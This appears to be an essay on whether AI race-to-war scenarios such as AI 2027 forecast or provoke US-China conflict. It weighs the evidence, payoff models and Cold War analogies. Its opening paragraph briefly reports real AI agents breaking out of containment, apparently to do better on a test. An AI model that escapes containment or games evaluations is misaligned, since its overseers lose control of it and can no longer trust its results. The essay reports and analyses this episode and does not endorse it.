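*AI 2027* anticipated part of this. In the scenario, a safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself. The real agents broke out half a year earlier, but apparently to do better on a test rather than to survive or take power. Few of the war scenarios include a break-out for a reason like this, but one could still cause an international crisis. If American agents broke into a Chinese company while looking for test answers, Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers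 and might well suspect the US government. The new incident channel could help in such a case if Chinese officials believed the American explanation.

*AI 2027* assumed that by mid-2026 the leading company could guard against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. After the break-outs, the AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic is that secure, because neither can reliably contain its own agents. Such a company would probably struggle to stop Chinese intelligence, so the theft that the scenario predicts remains plausible even though the Chinese merger has not happened.

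### What accurate technical forecasts can say about war

Technical forecasters have often succeeded by extending long-running trends. As Nardo points out, no trend line can show whether Washington and Beijing will race or negotiate, or whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. Nardo adds that the AI Futures Project's models treat the political response as an outside input. If so, the models could provide no information about war even if their AI forecasts were exactly right.

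If a scenario's technical forecasts have been accurate so far, the situation it describes is more likely to arise. Suppose that in April 2025 a reader gave a 40% chance that AI would advance roughly as fast as *AI 2027* described, and a 25% chance of war if it did. The chance of war by this route was then 10%. If the technical record since then leads the reader to raise the first figure to 70%, the chance of such a war rises to 17.5%. The 25% stays the same, because benchmark scores and revenue are not evidence of how a frightened government will behave.

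Only political events can change that second figure, and they will not all move it in the same direction. If China steals a leading model in 2027 and Washington responds with sanctions and a call on the incident channel, instead of cyberattacks and warships near Taiwan, *AI 2027* will have been right about the theft but wrong about the American response, which is the step that brings the two countries closer to war in the scenario.

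## Whether race-to-war stories make conflict more likely

If officials act on a scenario, it becomes one of the causes of what happens next. Critics of stories about an AI race fear that an author will describe China as racing for superintelligence, and that American officials will believe it and speed up their own country's projects or prepare to strike China's. Chinese leaders would notice and start to race in earnest. Each government would then have a real reason to fear the other, and one of them might attack.

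The criticism is older than most of the scenarios. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) described the language of a race as a danger separate from an actual race. They thought either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together.

### When a belief can start a race

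A false belief about a rival can cause a race only if the government would otherwise have held back. In RAND's one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, each country does best to sabotage the other whatever it expects the other to do, so a story about the rival would change nothing. The critics need a different game, in which both countries would rather hold back together than win alone. These payoffs are invented, with America's first:

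| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| America races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If American officials think there is a chance p that China is racing, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) to them on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so racing is better if p is above 50%. A story that raised their estimate from 40% to 60% would start a race. China would then do best to race too. Both countries would end up with 1 instead of 4, and the story would look accurate.

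If officials believe that winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3, they will race no matter what they think China is doing. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay could also have influenced readers in this way, because he argued both that China wanted superintelligence and that it would be a decisive prize.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, arguing that the race with China was largely a fiction. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close. In their view, the government mainly wanted companies to use AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports, and the real race to AGI was between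 American companies.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) gives more evidence against the idea that China is racing to build AGI. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore" ways to develop it. The government has not pooled the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

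Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it, and the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. Jacob Stokes found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing. A government racing in secret would also leave AGI out of its published plans, although it would have trouble hiding the data centres. China is clearly competing in AI, but there is little public evidence that its leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate other countries.

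### What American officials believe and do

American officials talk about a race. Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* includes a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In November 2024, the top recommendation of a commission that advises Congress on China was a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

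AI companies stood to gain from the story of a race. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI project like the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win "the AI War". Less than two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, warned that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage.

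Belief in a race has affected at least one decision. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports that Trump dropped an executive order hours before the planned signing because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China. But there were other arguments against the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump AI adviser who still had influence, saw a potentially existential race with China but also thought any federal regulation would hurt American companies and delay the benefits of AI. Someone with those views would probably oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry.

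Officials have used the race to justify opposite policies. President Biden's advisers restricted chip exports to keep China from reaching AGI first, while David Sacks argued for selling China American chips so that China would have less reason to make its own. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. If she is right, officials sometimes use the race story to win support for a policy they already wanted, and they might have found another argument without it.

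The decisions so far concern regulation, spending and trade. The public discussion of strikes on Chinese AI projects has come from think tanks such as CNAS, though the American government may have secret plans to attack them.

### *AI 2027* in Washington

Vice President Vance already favoured moving fast on AI two months before *AI 2027* came out. In February 2025, he told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

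In May Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) quotes the exchange.

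The online writer SE Gyges thinks this answer shows that *AI 2027* failed. Gyges argues that it reads as a thriller about a threatening China, possibly because one of its authors rewrote it to be more entertaining, and that this obscures its warning about safety. Only an American AI turns out to be safe in the story, so American victory and human survival become the same goal. Gyges also compares the plot to a business plan for OpenAI, since the government gives OpenBrain its competitors' compute.

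Defenders of the scenario point out that in the race ending an American AI kills almost everyone because American officials refused to slow down. Another reader thought Gyges was uncharitable to Vance. The reader argued that Washington had been trying to beat China at every new technology for a decade, so it was encouraging that a vice president did not dismiss a pause outright. The Paris speech supports this reply, because it shows that *AI 2027* did not create Vance's enthusiasm for speed. But nobody seems to have recorded what he thought of a pause before he read the scenario, so it is impossible to say whether reading it changed his mind, or in which direction.

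*AI 2027* offers an answer to Vance's question. In the slowdown ending, America slows down while China does not, and America still wins because it has five times as much compute. But the president then resumes racing and risks a nuclear war. A politician who already wanted to beat China could read that ending as encouragement.

Members of Congress have expressed both fears at once. At *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* about machines that had escaped human control (Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*). He also said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to Fox Business's *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy, had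 a similarly mixed response to *AI 2027*. He opposed a pause and wanted American companies to keep pushing ahead, but also wanted the US government to start talking to rival powers about AGI as soon as possible.

A few readers' reactions don't show how the story affects people in general, and nobody seems to have tested this with an experiment. Researchers could do so fairly easily by randomly assigning people to read one of three versions of the same scenario, with a Chinese rival two months behind, with no foreign rival, or with a rival that agrees to a deal, and then asking everyone the same questions about pauses, talks and strikes. About 390 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 40% and 50% support for talks. Congressional staff would be more informative than the general public, but much harder to recruit.

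### How China has responded

*AI 2027* may have done little to alarm Chinese readers, because many Chinese-language reports on it in spring 2025 apparently focused on the technology and left out DeepCent, the theft of the weights and the race with America. Stokes's 2026 report for CNAS is more likely to provoke a reaction. A Chinese-language news site put the proposal to strike Chinese data centres in its headline and called it extremely reckless. A Chinese official who saw only that headline might not learn that CNAS's own recommendation was much milder.

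There is some evidence that American talk of an AI race weakens people in China who want safety rules. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. An essay on the website of CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise warns that treating relations with America mainly as a race will increase mistrust.

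American policy has probably affected China's industry too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that some analysts think earlier American technology restrictions sped up China's progress by forcing it to rely on itself, though it adds that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions.

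But a country can want its own chips without wanting to be first to superintelligence. Within days of the American plan, China publicly responded by calling for global cooperation on AI governance. By November 2026, the two governments were discussing guardrails. This could be partly for show, but it doesn't fit the sequence the critics predict.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that holds back makes its opponents much less likely to race. Gwern writes in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* that a race is easy to win when nobody else is running, and asks what the winner would then do while its rivals caught up. Anyone who proposes a race should be able to answer this, since a lead of a year or two is worth little unless the leader plans to use it against somebody.

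### The charge of distraction

Biddle, a journalist at The Intercept, argues instead that politicians, the press and the technology industry are so absorbed by rogue AI that they neglect how armed forces already use AI. His example is the false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026. He points out that a chatbot caused that scare while people were directly supervising it, whereas how a rogue AI might end humanity remains vague.

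The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) had already made part of this argument. It warned that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling, because the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build and control it. It also said that an arms race in military AI is already under way.

Biddle is right that the ship incident deserved more attention, and a standard for checking intelligence written by AI would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives. But he does not show that people ignored the incident because they were worried about rogue AI. They might have ignored it anyway, since it ended without a shot being fired and the reporting relied on anonymous sources. Many of the wargames also cover the kind of military mistake he wants people to discuss.

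Biddle also writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, the fighting to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone. This is also a race-to-war story, but Biddle gives much less detail about the steps than *AI 2027* does.

### The case for telling the stories

*AI 2027* describes itself as a best guess about the future, not advice, and its race ending hardly makes racing look attractive. But the intent behind the story does not determine how people use it.

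A better defence is that a warning can prevent what it describes. If officials read about a war that began with a misunderstanding and set up a communication channel to avoid such misunderstandings, the war may never happen and the forecast will look wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that very few people were using concrete stories to think about superintelligence. He and his colleagues have since argued for a deal with China in *AI 2040*.

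If people who fear a race stopped publishing scenarios, officials in Washington would still hear about the race from companies that want contracts and from analysts who want to win it. The congressional commission had already asked for its AGI programme five months before *AI 2027* appeared.

The experience of the people who run Intelligence Rising also suggests that race stories don't simply make people hawkish. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that years of running the game made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI, but also more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that left Western countries their autonomy. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. The three facilitators are a tiny and unusual sample.

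A story could make a race more likely and still make war less likely. Suppose that the chance of a race is 60% without the story, and that the chance of war is 10% if there is a race and 2% if there isn't. The overall chance of war is then 6.8%. If the story's only effect is to raise the chance of a race to 65%, the overall chance of war rises to 7.2%. But if the story also leads the two governments to prepare for accidents, and this cuts the chance of war in a race from 10% to 9%, the overall chance falls to about 6.6%. Critics who say the story encourages racing and defenders who say it encourages precautions could therefore both be right.

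### The missile gap and *The Day After*

In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap". By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, far fewer than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles.

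Pethokoukis quotes an analysis of the strategist James Schlesinger that helps explain the error. American analysts assumed that Soviet planners shared their priorities. But the Soviet military, remembering the German invasion of 1941, worried most about an attack from Western Europe and put more effort into shorter-range weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Americans are making a similar mistake about China when they assume it must want AGI as much as Silicon Valley does.

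The United States then deployed about a thousand new long-range missiles, even though Kennedy's officials soon knew that the missile gap did not exist. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for America's lead, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. This is close to the sequence critics fear, in which a false story about a rival helps produce a real arms race and a crisis that could have ended in nuclear war. But the superpowers would surely have built many missiles anyway, and Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

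*The Day After*, a television film about the effects of a nuclear war on people in Kansas and Missouri, is the usual example of a story that helped to prevent a war. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. President Reagan had seen it a month earlier and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He began to speak more gently about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles.

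The film's influence is easy to exaggerate. Reagan also concluded in his diary that America needed a deterrent, and new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany a few days after the broadcast. Surveys found little immediate change in the public's views on nuclear policy. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, probably contributed much more to the treaty than the film did.

Even so, the two stories encouraged different responses. For people who believed in the missile gap, the obvious remedy was to build more missiles. *The Day After* leaves it unclear who fired first and focuses on the victims, so more missiles would not have seemed much of a solution. *AI 2027* contains both kinds of story. Readers who see its figures for compute and months of lead may ask how America can stay ahead, while its race ending shows why staying ahead might not save them. In the Douthat interview,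 Vance talked about both dangers, but when he had to choose, he worried about China.

### Which links have evidence

The evidence is much better for the beginning of the critics' sequence than for the end:

| Link | What supports it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and companies describe China as racing for AGI | Essays, advertisements and lobbying since 2017 | Documented |
| American officials believe it | Their speeches, although some may not mean what they say | Largely documented, but mostly from before *AI 2027* |
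| They race because of it | Chip controls and the dropped executive order | Documented in part, since officials had other reasons too |
| They prepare strikes because of it | Proposals from think tanks | Conjecture |
| China starts to race in response | More self-reliance and complaints from Chinese experts, but no known project to build superintelligence | Mostly conjecture |
| The race ends in war | The missile gap and the Cuban crisis, which stopped short of war | Conjecture |

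If the United States and China fought over AI in 2028, scenario writers could claim to have predicted the war while their critics accused them of helping to cause it. To tell which was right, historians would need to know what the leaders believed before they read the stories and what they did afterwards.
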